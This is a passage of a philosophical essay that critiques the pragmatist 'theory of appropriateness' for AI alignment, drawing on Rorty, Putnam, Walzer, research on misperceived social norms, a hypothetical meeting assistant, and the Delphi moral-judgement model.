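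In the 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues extend the idea to rationality. They argue that listing the options, estimating their consequences and choosing the best is a script that some communities teach and enforce. Journals reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility theory, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. People elsewhere do well without the script. Expert bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most of them explained their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". Yet hunters use these bows to get most of the meat in the Hadza diet.

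All this invites the charge of relativism, roughly the view that each community's morality is correct for that community. Leibo and colleagues answer, "This is not relativism; it's pragmatism in the face of value pluralism." They say a quilt needs sound stitching whatever its pattern, and researchers can study the stitching rigorously. In the personhood paper, they add that relativists believe in local moral truths, whereas pragmatists don't talk about moral truths at all. Pragmatists can still criticise a norm for its consequences or by appealing to other norms. For example, if a culture has organised its life around a harmful slogan, they can show its members data about the harm. Rorty's *Universalist Grandeur, Romantic Depth, Pragmatist Cunning* traces the fear of relativism to Plato's reaction against Protagoras, who held that man is the measure of all things.

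### What the objection asks for

Much of this is persuasive, but it doesn't answer the is-ought objection. Someone who asks for the missing premise in the office example isn't asking for a truth that stands outside every culture. "An AI ought to treat the staff fairly" would be enough, and a thoroughgoing pragmatist could believe it because they grew up in a society that values fairness. The objection is only that a description of the office doesn't contain that premise.

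A pragmatist might also argue that if standards of evidence are norms, then every description depends on norms, and there are no pure "is" statements for the is-ought gap to start from. Even if that's right, the norms behind a description are seldom the ones that a recommendation needs. For example, to establish that colleagues ask Priya to take the notes at 80% of meetings, someone has to accept norms like "trust the transcripts" and "count every meeting". But two people who share these norms completely can still disagree about who should take the notes, because the norms concern what to believe about the office.

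The case for blurring fact and opinion is also weaker than it looks. It relies on how hard it is for people inside a culture to tell important rules from silly ones, and Leibo and colleagues cite the poisonous berry experiment as evidence. But the pink berries were poisonous whether or not a group had a taboo on them, so that taboo was useful even if no agent could have told it apart from the silly ones.

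### Useful for what, and to whom?

Pragmatists themselves say that usefulness is always usefulness for some purpose. The personhood paper takes one of its main examples from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment, so people can recover damages even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts might similarly seize the operating funds of an AI agent with no identifiable owner. The maritime law is useful to people whom the ship has injured, but the owner would find it much more useful if claimants could sue only people. We call the law useful without qualification because we already think that owners should pay for the damage they cause.

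The same paper discusses digital identities for humans and AI agents, and says that the "paramount objective" in designing them must be to prevent a market in credentials that prove someone is human. The authors worry that poor people would sell theirs to AI agents trying to escape sanctions. But this market would be useful to a seller who needs the money, and to whoever profits from the agent. They can give good reasons for preventing it anyway, such as holding AI agents accountable and protecting the poor from exploitation. Those are reasons to put some people's purposes ahead of others', and the word "useful" doesn't express them.

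A pragmatist can reply that we also criticise purposes in the light of other purposes, and that this need never end in a purpose that justifies all the rest. That seems to describe fairly how people deliberate. But at each stage, somebody relies on a purpose they endorse rather than merely report. If the company says the note-taking custom is useful because it gets the notes written, Priya can ask whether it is useful for treating people equally. The company then has to say whether it cares about equal treatment.

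### Who has to live together?

Leibo and colleagues prefer the question "How can we live together?" to the alignment question, but it leaves open who "we" are. Baghramian (2007), in *Three Pragmatisms*, explains that for Rorty, when someone uses a word like "warranted", we can always ask "to whom?", and the answer is "us, at our best". Rorty meant educated, tolerant liberals who are willing to debate and keep an open mind. He called his position ethnocentrism. He thought that we have to favour our own group in practice and can't justify doing so without arguing in a circle, but he also wanted to extend "us" to as many people as possible.

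Leibo and colleagues can't simply adopt this answer, because they want a framework that also works for communities that aren't liberal. Their account of personhood makes the question harder. They hold that personhood is a status that each community confers by treating an entity as a person. This is plausible as history. They note that Aristotle did not regard women or slaves as legal persons who could take part in the city's moral and political life. But it means that the existing members decide who else belongs to "we". The citizens of such a city could find a way for "we" to live together that suited them well and still kept the slaves enslaved.

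The authors describe how more and more groups have gained rights in Western societies since the 18th century. Their theory can record this change, but calling it an improvement takes a normative commitment, such as Rorty's wish to extend "us". That wish also seems to require an ordinary belief that other people are real. First Things' *Rorty, the disappointed realist* quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's objection that solidarity makes no sense if our friends' thoughts and experiences are merely the objects of beliefs that help us cope.

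In the personhood paper, Leibo and colleagues also adopt a guiding principle that "any theory that declares most people to be irrational or immoral is untenable". They mention arguments for veganism, which most people reject rather than change how they live. If the principle is a prediction about which arguments will change behaviour, it's often right. But an argument can fail to persuade a community and still be correct, even by standards that the community itself later adopts. John Woolman's early objections to slavery did not end it among his fellow Quakers, who later came round to them. (The principle may also rule out less than it appears to, since one can think that a practice is wrong without thinking that the people who follow it are immoral.)

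### Occam's razor as a local norm

The 2026 paper ends with an argument that seems to conflict with its own account of rationality. Leibo and colleagues argue that since their theory needs fewer assumptions than rational-choice theories, "by Occam's razor, it ought to be the preferred theory". But they also think that standards of reasoning, which include a preference for simpler theories, are local norms. It isn't obvious why anyone outside the community that holds this norm should accept the argument.

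Rorty would have had a good answer to the demand for a further justification. Baghramian quotes his view that we can't justify our beliefs to everybody, only to people whose beliefs already overlap with ours to some extent. Cognitive scientists and economists mostly prefer the simpler of two theories that explain the same data. The authors can argue from this norm, which they share with these readers, and don't have to claim that every rational being must accept it.

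This answer works, and it works because the argument has a normative premise. Written out, it runs:

1. The theory of appropriateness explains the same behaviour as rational-choice theories with fewer assumptions. (Descriptive)
2. If two theories explain the same behaviour, we ought to prefer the one with fewer assumptions. (Normative)
3. Therefore we ought to prefer the theory of appropriateness.

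The bridge premise is Occam's razor, which the authors mention by name. They didn't need a foundation outside all cultures to use it. A critic who asks for the corresponding premise in their advice about AI is asking them to name that premise too, again without such a foundation.

The premise about AI is harder to defend in one respect. Leibo and colleagues say that standards of reasoning can gain support by leading to successful predictions, especially in communities that accept correction from the physical world. If the elders taught a bad way to make bows, hunters would bring home less meat and count this as a failure. But when the assistant assigns Priya the note-taking for a third year, the notes get written and the meeting ends on time. Whether the custom has failed depends on what we think a division of work should achieve.

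### Putnam's quarrel with Rorty

Putnam is a good test of whether these objections depend on the sharp division between facts and values that pragmatists reject, because he rejected it too. According to Baghramian, Putnam held that all knowledge of fact presupposes value judgements and that any view we have of the world reflects some of our interests. In *Hilary Putnam and the Relativist Menace*, Rorty (2010) reports that he and Putnam shared a lot of views that many philosophers don't accept, so people often asked each of them where he disagreed with the other.

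Putnam also objected to the common picture of pragmatists as judging beliefs by how well they help people get what they want. When the pragmatist philosopher Robert Brandom described the classical pragmatists this way, Putnam called it a bad misreading of Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, though a fair description of Rorty. So when Leibo and colleagues say that the pragmatist replaces the true with the practical, they are describing one disputed kind of pragmatism.

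Putnam and Rorty disagreed mainly over what makes one norm or belief better than another. Rorty held that objectivity is only agreement within a community of inquirers that keeps expanding. Putnam thought that a statement can be warranted or unwarranted regardless of what most of one's cultural peers would say, but he did not think this required a view from outside human life. Conant (1990), in *Introduction to Realism with a Human Face*, describes him as looking for what is "objective humanly speaking". Putnam thought that our everyday ways of settling ethical disputes can often produce objective resolutions, and that this is "objectivity enough".

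Suppose everyone in the office, Priya included, thinks the note-taking custom is fair. Putnam can say they might all be wrong. Rorty can say something similar, because he allowed that a belief might satisfy all our present standards and still not be true. He took this as a gesture towards a better-informed future audience, a "better us". But the future audience might be worse. The company might spend ten years hiring people who think women shouldn't have jobs at all. To explain why their verdict wouldn't count, we need to say what makes an audience better, other than that it comes later.

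The personhood paper is on Rorty's side of this dispute. T. M. Scanlon tests moral principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Leibo and colleagues reinterpret reasonableness as a form of appropriateness, which a community confers. They say that people would deem an AI's objection reasonable if the prevailing norm was not to sanction the AI for making it. If the same goes for humans, Priya's refusal to take the notes isn't reasonable, because women who refuse get a cool look. That accurately describes what the office deems reasonable, but if it also determined what is reasonable, the penalty for objecting would count as evidence against the objection.

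Geras (1995) raises a related worry in *Language, Truth and Justice*: "If there is no truth, there is no injustice." Geras argues that if truth is wholly internal to a community's practices, victims can only tell their own story and can't say what really happened. This doesn't quite apply to Leibo and colleagues, who accept that better information might settle some disagreements, as when Priya counts the meetings. But they would need to keep accepting this even if Priya's coworkers had a norm of ignoring such counts.

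Putnam appealed to what is reasonable while accepting that reason depends on history and context, so Baghramian asks whose reason he meant. Even logicians disagree about basic principles. Baghramian suggests that some norms come with an activity and bind anyone who takes part in it. For example, nobody can count without saying "two" after "one". Something similar may hold in ethics, since having ethical concerns is part of being human. That may be right, but it's too general to help the meeting assistant. The colleagues who leave the notes to Priya have ethical concerns too, and may be very conscientious about repaying money they borrow.

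Voparil (2026) defends a more demanding reading of Rorty, in which he endorses reasoned judgements of better and worse by standards internal to a practice. On this reading, Rorty wants conversation to promote inclusion and humility, and wants people to understand their opponents rather than defeat them. This would support Priya much better, because people who aim at inclusion can't treat the custom as settled before asking the women about it. But the aim of inclusion comes from Rorty, not from a description of the office.

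Standards internal to a practice also conflict. One colleague could use the company's policy of equal treatment to criticise the custom. This is internal criticism, which appeals to a community's other norms or commitments. Another colleague could use the custom to criticise the policy, as an idea from head office that ignores how the team works. The pragmatist points out that we can criticise one set of norms by appealing to another, but this applies equally to both colleagues. Most of us would side with the first, but we would do so because we endorse equal treatment.

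### The exchange on LessWrong

The authors posted a version of the quilt paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and readers objected to several parts of it. One commenter said the authors had misunderstood the people they were criticising. The commenter held that values are free parameters in rational behaviour, meaning two perfectly rational people can want different things. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal about what humanity would want if we knew more, would then apply only where people's values agree, without forcing them to agree.

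Leibo replied that the authors reject this part. In their theory, conventions, norms and institutions cause people's values. Someone who grows up hearing rock music and goes to concerts with friends comes to think "I am the kind of person who likes rock music", and then chooses to listen to more of it. Leibo added that people can't easily tell which of their values other cultures share. So when AI safety researchers look for where human values agree, they look from within their own culture, and to outsiders this looks the same as imposing agreement.

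Leibo's point about outsiders is a fair warning to anyone who tries to put Yudkowsky's idea into practice. The point about causes doesn't refute the commenter, because explaining where people's values come from doesn't show that rationality alone could settle what those values should be.

It also creates a problem for judging AI by its usefulness. If a streaming service plays nothing but rock until its customers love rock, their satisfaction doesn't show that it did better than a service that taught its customers to love Schubert. Likewise, if the meeting assistant keeps picking Priya until everyone finds it natural, the assistant has partly caused their approval.

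Another commenter noticed that the paper relies heavily on feedback procedures, and suggested that some overall goals would help us judge whether the procedures are doing what we want. The commenter proposed only that if two paths achieve similar levels of coordination, we could prefer the one that people would be happier with in hindsight. Hindsight has the same problem as the streaming service, since a path can shape the people who later judge it. But the commenter was right that we need some goal. Otherwise we can't distinguish a feedback procedure that improves an AI's behaviour from one that only makes it more like whatever people already approve of.

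Leibo told one commenter that nothing in their comments showed why it was important to have "anything resembling a single objective". This may be a good reply to people who want one objective for all humanity, but an office can have goals for its assistant without having an objective for all humanity.

In reply to a further comment that biology also shapes people's values, Leibo agreed that such effects are real and measurable, but said that all theories are wrong in some ways and we can judge them only by whether they are useful. That is a sensible way to choose between models of behaviour, but a model can be useful for prediction without being a good guide to what to do, as the forecasting tool showed.

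These commenters address the theory of appropriateness directly, but their objections are not quite the is-ought charge. Putnam was responding to Rorty, not to this theory. Spizzirri makes the is-ought charge against methods that learn from human data in general, and no published paper seems to make it against this theory by name. One of Spizzirri's arguments still applies to the theory. Spizzirri argues that assuming a normative framework and using data only to fill in the details "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", because the choice of framework is itself normative. Spizzirri's example is the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function, which Leibo and colleagues don't make. But "an AI ought to do what is appropriate" is also a normative framework, and a community's sanctions fill in its details.

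### Advice with an "if"

The papers' advice is easiest to defend as a conditional claim that AI should be built this way if you want diverse groups to live together stably. Leibo and colleagues encourage this reading when they compare their starting point to the choice of a parallel axiom in geometry, which depends on whether you want to study a flat surface or a sphere. They say they choose to treat disagreement as permanent because this is more practical for coexistence.

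Read this way, the advice doesn't need a moral premise. "If you want to reach the island on foot, go at low tide" is true or false as a matter of fact, and so is the advice about AI. Strictly, we may need to add that people ought to take the necessary means to their ends, but few people would dispute that. Researchers can also use the conditional to work out what evidence to look for. If AI systems that adapted to each community increased conflict between communities, the advice would be wrong by its own standard.

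The drawback is that a conditional gives no reason to people who don't share its aim, and not enough reason to people who do, because nearly all of them want other things as well. The quilt paper mentions the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States as a case of coercion upholding a law that many people disliked. In 1957, President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend a previously all-white high school. Leaving the school segregated would probably have caused less conflict, at least for a while, though perhaps segregation was bound to cause worse conflict in the end. But few people who supported the students would have changed their minds on learning that segregation could have lasted peacefully for another century.

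Leibo and colleagues go beyond the conditional when they call moving from moral unification to conflict management "both desirable and urgent". An engineer can explain what would make a bridge stand up without wanting it built, but not while calling it urgent. One LessWrong commenter asked whether they wanted a thin morality for the whole world, one that lets AI take part in different cultures without raising conflict to an unacceptable level. That seems close to their view, and it is a moral position that many people could support. Its defenders would have to say how much conflict is unacceptable and which goals would justify some conflict.

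## What should an AI do when the norms are unjust or misperceived?

Joel Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can support terrible practices. Under the heading "Pathological appropriateness" in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they write that there is "no neat mapping of 'appropriate' to 'morally good'". Their example is slavery, which was worth a great deal of conflict to end. People once considered it appropriate and now find it abhorrent.

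But that remark only describes a past attitude and a present one. Someone who thinks slavery was already wrong in 1800, when many people approved of it, is making a claim that no record of changing attitudes contains. Even as a description, the remark needs qualifying, because presumably few enslaved people considered slavery appropriate.

The same part of the paper gives a smaller example, closer to the meeting assistant case. Leibo and colleagues list appropriate behaviour that also helps other people, such as keeping promises or doing one's share of the administrative work, but note that women do more than their share of some of these jobs. An office may need someone to take notes, and may thank whoever does it, but still be unfair about who has to do it.

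Another problem is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but wrongly think that most others accept it. An AI that followed such a norm would be enforcing a rule that most people don't want.

### Who gets the thankless jobs

In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues studied the kind of task that the meeting assistant hands out, one that everyone wants done but would rather leave to someone else because it does little for a career. At a large public university, the chair of the faculty senate had emailed 3,271 academics to ask for committee volunteers. Few people volunteered, but the rate was higher among women (7.0%) than among men (2.6%). Women made up about a quarter of the faculty and 37.5% of the committee members.

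Perhaps women like committees more. To test this, the researchers designed a game in which the task had no appeal of its own. Three students at computers had up to two minutes to click a button on the screen. If nobody clicked, they got $1 each. If someone did, that person got $1.25 and the other two got $2 each. Each student therefore earned more if someone clicked, and the most if someone else did. Over ten rounds in mixed-sex sessions, women clicked 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

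When the researchers ran sessions with only men or only women, the difference disappeared. Both sexes clicked about 2.7 times, and all-male groups found a volunteer about as often as all-female ones. Babcock and colleagues conclude that beliefs explain the gap better than preferences do. In mixed groups, people expect a woman to volunteer, so men feel less need to do it and women feel more.

In another experiment, a fourth student looked at photographs of the other three and asked one of them to click. In mixed groups, each woman had a 39% chance of being asked and each man had a 27% chance. Female students favoured asking women about as much as male students did. Students clicked 65.5% of the time when asked and 14% of the time otherwise.

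This is a problem for an assistant that learns from transcripts. Priya may often offer to take the notes because she expects that Tom won't, and the assistant could mistake her offers for evidence that she doesn't mind. The assistant also makes a request when it puts someone's name in the calendar, and in the experiment a request made people more than four times as likely to do the job.

Babcock, Recalde and Vesterlund (2017) studied what happens to people who refuse. They had 160 students play a similar game, and in half the sessions the student making the request could pay to reduce the earnings of the student who received it. Women again got more requests. But when nobody clicked, requesters penalised men and women about equally. Male requesters cut men's earnings by an average of 18.1 cents and women's by 19.3 cents, while female requesters cut men's by 7.0 cents and women's by 5.8 cents.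 Neither difference was statistically significant.

Real offices may be less even-handed than this. Most of the penalties were small, and losing a few cents to a stranger isn't much like getting a cool look from a colleague. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people judge women more harshly than men for refusing to help.

The experiment shows that what people do can differ from what they punish, which matters because Leibo and colleagues define a norm by its sanctions. Judging by the penalties alone, the students' rule was that anyone asked to click should click, whether man or woman. The unfairness came from the choice of whom to ask. A system that learned only from the penalties would not learn whom to ask, while one that learned from the requests would ask women.

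### Norms that few people want

In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported four studies of Princeton students' attitudes to drinking. They asked students how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On average, students rated the average student as more comfortable than they rated themselves. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, say that most students believe their peers are uniformly more comfortable with campus drinking than they are.

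One of the 1993 studies tracked students over a semester. The men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had mistakenly perceived, though the women's did not. So a misperceived norm can turn into a sincerely held one, at least for some people. Even if an AI finds that people privately approve of a norm, they may have come to approve of it because they overestimated how much everyone else did.

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and on average each knew about half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered rewards for correctly guessing how many others in the session had agreed, and about three quarters of the men guessed too low.

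Half of the men, chosen at random, then learned the true number for their session. Each man could then either take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who hadn't learned the number, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. When the researchers phoned the men three to five months later, about 6% of wives in the uninformed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 16% in the informed group. The study was too small to establish whether more wives in the informed group had found work.

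A national survey of about 1,500 married men gave similar results. Although 82% supported women working outside the home, only 4% had a wife who did, and 92% underestimated how many others supported it. The men might have been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check this, the researchers gave some of them a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any particular one. Comparing lists with and without the statement about women gave an estimate of 80% support, close to the 82% found by asking directly.

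In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in malls for 20% more pay. Of the women who heard nothing about the national survey, 18% chose the malls. Hearing that 82% of the men supported women working outside the home raised that share by 15 percentage points.

These results are impressive, but the 87% may include men who think that women should be allowed to work and still prefer that their own wives stay at home. Even among the men who learned the true number, about two thirds took the gift card. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects family life. Misperception probably explains only part of the difference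 between what the men said and what their households did.

Still, suppose one of these men had asked a chatbot what the neighbours would think if his wife took a job. A chatbot that had learned from how people behaved, or from what they said about each other, would have told him to expect disapproval. A better answer would have been that most men like his neighbours say they support it, and that most of them underestimate how many others do. A chatbot could give this answer without taking a position on whether women ought to work.

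### Four things "the norm" can mean

An instruction to follow the norm could refer to what people do, what they punish, what they privately approve of, or what they think others approve of. In the office, these could all be different. Suppose six of the eight colleagues say in an anonymous survey that they would prefer a rota, but all eight guess that most of the others like things as they are.

| What "the norm" means | Where the assistant would look | Who takes the notes |
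|---|---|---|
| What people do | Old calendars and transcripts | Usually Priya |
| What people punish | Reactions to anyone who declines | One of the women |
| What people privately approve of | The survey | Whoever is next on the rota |
| What people think others approve of | Their guesses about the survey | Usually Priya |

All four rows could be accurate at once. More data might make each row more precise, but the manager couldn't learn from it which one the assistant ought to use.

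We also can't settle the matter by looking up the definition of a norm. The office has a norm by the sanction-based definition of Leibo and colleagues, but not by the one in *Explaining Norms*, because few people there hold the attitude that definition requires. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm, roughly, as a rule people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most others follow it and think people should. On that definition the office may well have a norm, even though the expectations are mistaken. Social scientists can choose whichever definition explains the most, but that doesn't determine whom the assistant should pick.

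Following private approval gives people what they want, but it leads to a rota in this office partly by luck. If six of the eight had privately wanted to leave the notes to the women, the same method would have given the job to Priya.

Segregation is another example. Bursztyn and colleagues mention evidence that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. Correcting that mistake would have been useful, because people's actual views were better than others supposed. But in a town where most white residents did support segregation, an accurate poll would only have shown the dissenters how few they were.

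Someone also has to decide whose approval to count. The main Saudi experiment measured husbands' opinions, for the good reason that husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives worked. But if an AI advised women on whether to take a job by consulting whoever had the final word, it would be assuming that husbands should have it.

### When the machine is part of the evidence

Robot ethicists have raised related objections to machines that comply with norms. A robot that upholds an unpopular norm gives everyone who sees it further evidence that the norm is popular. In the office, a system that has supposedly learned what the team wants puts Priya's name in the calendar every week. Each of the six people who would prefer a rota then has a little more reason to think nobody else would.

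Asking people which norms they want a machine to follow is an improvement, but a narrow majority can impose its norms on everyone else, and large majorities have supported some appalling ones. People may also bring old habits into the design without noticing. Staff who sincerely believe in equal treatment might still ask for a male voice on a robot that gives orders and a female voice on one that helps.

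It is also hard for a machine to tell whether someone who breaks a norm is misbehaving or starting a better one. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes Rosa Parks as a norm entrepreneur, someone who deliberately breaks a norm to show disapproval and weaken its hold. An AI helping bus passengers behave appropriately in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 would have told Parks to give up her seat. The theory can explain why she refused, and why one person acting alone seldom changes a norm. But a man who keeps telling sexist jokes at work because he resents the rule against them and hopes others will start ignoring it also fits the definition of a norm entrepreneur. An AI would need a reason beyond that definition to support Parks and not him.

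None of this means that the meeting assistant should start lecturing the staff about sexism. It has to put somebody's name in the calendar, and it can use a rota without making a speech. It could also tell the team that most of them would prefer one. (In a group of eight, even an anonymous total might give someone away, so it should agree in advance on what it will report.)

Even if the survey had shown that most of the staff approved of the division of work, the assistant should still use a rota, because their approval wouldn't make it fair to Priya. That is a moral judgement, and the company would have to be willing to defend it to the staff who disagree.

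### Can a community criticise itself?

A defender of the theory might reply that we don't need an outside moral judgement, because communities usually have the means to condemn their own worst practices. Michael Walzer is the best-known defender of this kind of internal criticism, and Leibo and colleagues take the distinction between thick and thin morality from him.

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), Walzer argues that social critics can interpret the morality they already share with the people they are criticising, without having to discover or invent a new one. One of his examples is the biblical prophet Amos, who accused the Israelites of oppressing the poor in violation of a code they claimed to live by. Walzer says critics can usually find principles to use against people in power, because those people appeal to principles themselves to convince others that their power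 is justified.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave a famous example of this in 1852, when he asked an audience in Rochester, New York, what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave. He praised the principles of the Declaration of Independence, so his listeners could see that he had a point without adopting a foreign morality.

This is an attractive model for an AI. The meeting assistant could tell the manager that the company has a policy of equal treatment and that women have taken the notes at nearly every meeting for two years. Both statements are descriptive, and the manager can draw the conclusion. People may also take this kind of criticism better than a sermon. Similarly, the researchers in the Saudi experiment only told the men what others in the room thought and didn't argue with anyone.

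But when a community's commitments conflict, its members can give up the better one. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, acknowledged that Thomas Jefferson and most leading statesmen of his time had thought slavery wrong in principle. Stephens said they were mistaken, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea, that Black people were not the equals of white people. His view was much worse than that of Douglass's audience, though more consistent. Douglass couldn't accuse him of betraying the Declaration's principle of equality, because Stephens had openly rejected it.

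Internal criticism also does little for people whom a community's commitments don't cover. Suppose the staff adopt a rota and then, to spare themselves the trouble, give the notes to an agency temp every week. The equal treatment policy mentions only employees, so nobody has broken it. It could be fair to interpret the spirit of the policy as covering temps too, but if the staff reply that they only meant to be fair to each other, they may be right about what they meant. Walzer thought that strangers could appeal to a minimal code against things like murder and gross cruelty, but an AI that relied on such a code would be relying on a moral premise.

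Members whom the community has silenced are in a similar position. Internal criticism requires that members can speak and that others will listen. Bursztyn and colleagues found in a further survey that men who rarely discussed women's work with male friends and relatives had much larger misperceptions than men who often did. Where speaking up is dangerous and not just awkward, the best criticisms of a practice may never be recorded anywhere an AI could learn from them. An AI that learned the values of a slave society from its newspapers, sermons and court records would mostly learn what the slaveholders valued. A capable AI might be able to work out the missing objections itself, but only if its developers wanted it to look for them.

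The hardest case is a community whose norms are cruel but consistent with one another. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer held that a society is just if its members live according to their shared understandings, and he accepted that a caste society could in principle meet this standard. He thought that a visitor to a village where everyone really believed in caste could still try to persuade the villagers that their beliefs were false. That seems right for a visitor, but an AI might have a larger role. If the villagers put it in charge of dividing the harvest, it would have to choose who got the smallest share while they were still debating caste.

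### The extremist network's chatbot

One commenter on the online version of the quilt paper liked the idea of a patchwork but thought that some things are simply moral atrocities. If a community considered one of them essential to its culture, the commenter would push back rather than look for a compromise. The commenter preferred a few guiding principles, including concern for all beings that can feel, without a complete specification of morality.

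The quilt paper partly addresses this worry. It denies that "anything goes" and says that diverse societies often rely on widely held condemnations of extreme acts, such as war crimes. It treats these condemnations as principles that people defend for practical reasons, to protect pluralism and stop coexistence from breaking down, and not as timeless values. Such principles would rule out many atrocities, because massacres tend to spread conflict. They might not rule out cruelty in an isolated community that threatens nobody else. If parents there torture a disobedient child, the main wrong is what happens to the child, and the torture may have no effect on coexistence elsewhere.

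*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes a hypothetical company that provides a general-purpose base model, which communities and app developers adapt to their own norms. An extremist social network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The authors ask whether the provider should try to stop this, or whether doing so would be an inappropriate use of power. They answer that there is "clearly no single answer to this kind of question" and that the right response will depend on the circumstances and the law.

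Circumstances do matter. A novelist might want help writing a character who denies the Holocaust, and a teacher might want a chatbot to play a denier so that students can practise replying. The law also varies, since Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and generally legal in the United States. But the extremist network differs from the novelist and the teacher because it wants its members to believe the lie. Its chatbot is a difficult case for the theory of appropriateness because members approve when it denies the Holocaust and would complain if it stopped. An AI that knew its context, accepted the community's customisation and kept learning from feedback would get better at denying the Holocaust.

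The authors suggest that companies might involve the people affected in writing a policy that respects niche communities while "avoiding the red lines of others". This is a reasonable start, but many groups have red lines. Holocaust survivors may object to the extremist chatbot, and a conservative religious group may object just as strongly to a chatbot that supports gay teenagers. A policy that gave way to every sincere objection would block both. Counting the objectors doesn't help either, since in some countries far more people would object to the second chatbot than to the first.

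An appeal to legitimacy has the same problem. Leibo and colleagues treat a powerful body's action as legitimate if the less powerful consider it appropriate. If the provider shuts down the chatbot, the network's members will think it has abused its power. If the provider does nothing, many Jewish people will think it has failed in its responsibilities. Both groups are less powerful than the provider, so the provider has to decide which is right.

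Competition might restrain some communities. The authors expect that a community that fails to police harmful discrimination will attract few new users if people can leave easily, though they acknowledge that leaving a close-knit community may be hard. Competition may work for apps, but it works less well in the office, where Priya would have to find another job, and hardly at all for the extremist network, whose members joined because they like its norms.

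The paper also discusses companion chatbots, which build a relationship with one user. It retells the story of a man who swapped racist memes with a friend, each trying to shock the other, and who came to believe them within six months. A chatbot that adapted to its user could influence the user in the same way. The paper therefore suggests that companions should represent the norms of the wider society and gently object when users violate them, for example by saying that their language may hurt people. This would help when the wider society is more decent than the user. But in a segregated town, the same chatbot would gently object to a white user who wanted to invite a Black colleague to dinner.

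That leaves the safeguards in the base model. Under the paper's proposal, the provider would be responsible for "fundamental safety, ethical, and legal safeguards", and the developers who adapt the model would handle secondary questions of appropriateness. This division is sensible because it would let a provider refuse to supply a Holocaust denier while letting comedy writers decide how rude their chatbot should be.

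But the provider would need to know which safeguards are fundamental. It can't tell from punishments, since people may enforce silly rules just as harshly. The law is a better guide, but it isn't always good. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, an American who helped someone escape from slavery could go to prison, even in a free state. A base model with only legal safeguards would have refused to help anyone hide a runaway. So the provider also needs the ethical safeguards. It can't choose those by asking what each community considers appropriate, because the safeguards are supposed to limit what communities can do.

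A good reason to keep such safeguards few is that a mistake in one community's chatbot mainly affects that community and the people it deals with, whereas a mistake in the base model affects everyone who builds on it. A provider that forbids Holocaust denial in every copy of its model is making a moral judgement on behalf of all of them. It should state that judgement and its reasons so that people outside the company can dispute them.

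## What happens when AI systems are built to follow recorded human judgements?

A company could collect a huge number of ordinary people's moral judgements and train a model to predict them, instead of choosing moral safeguards itself. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2025) describes an attempt to do this, a system called Delphi. Delphi is old now but still a good test case, because its developers insisted that it was purely descriptive and then put it online, where people sent it more than four million queries.

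### A textbook made of judgements

Delphi's training data, which the developers call a "moral textbook", consists of 1.7 million short descriptions of situations, each paired with a judgement. Nearly nine in ten of these come from a single earlier dataset. Its creators took everyday situations from sources such as the Dear Abby advice column and the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", and paid crowdworkers to write rules of thumb about them, for example that it's rude to run the blender at 5 a.m.

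The developers took a language model with 11 billion parameters and some earlier training in common-sense reasoning, and trained it further on these pairs. Delphi classes a new situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a phrase like "It's rude". It handles context fairly well. For example, it labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as bad.

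Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gives the correct judgement 92.8% of the time. This figure appears to be the average of 91.2% and 94.3%, the shares of Delphi's phrases that crowdworkers found plausible in two kinds of task. On the stricter task of sorting situations into the three classes, Delphi matched the recorded label 80.4% of the time. Delphi clearly did better than GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, but its lead is best put at about ten points. GPT-3 scored 60.2% when given no examples of the task, but 82.8% when given thirty.

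More importantly, "correct" here means that a majority of three crowdworkers agreed. A perfect score would show that Delphi never surprised them.

Some of the failures were bizarre:

- Practising the drums at 12:00 or 12:15 was okay, but at 12:30 it was rude.
- Torturing a cat in secret was cruel, but torturing one "if others don't see it" was okay.
- Genocide was wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs".
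- Eating with the left hand in India was normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

These are failures even for a system that only tries to describe opinion, since hardly anyone thinks that creating jobs excuses genocide. Better engineering could fix them without anyone having to decide what is right.

To test Delphi for bias, its developers combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 groups of people, producing about 8,000 sentences like "poor people have the right to own property". They counted each failure to agree as evidence of bias. Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of the sentences overall and about 6% of those involving social class or wealth. When the developers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%.

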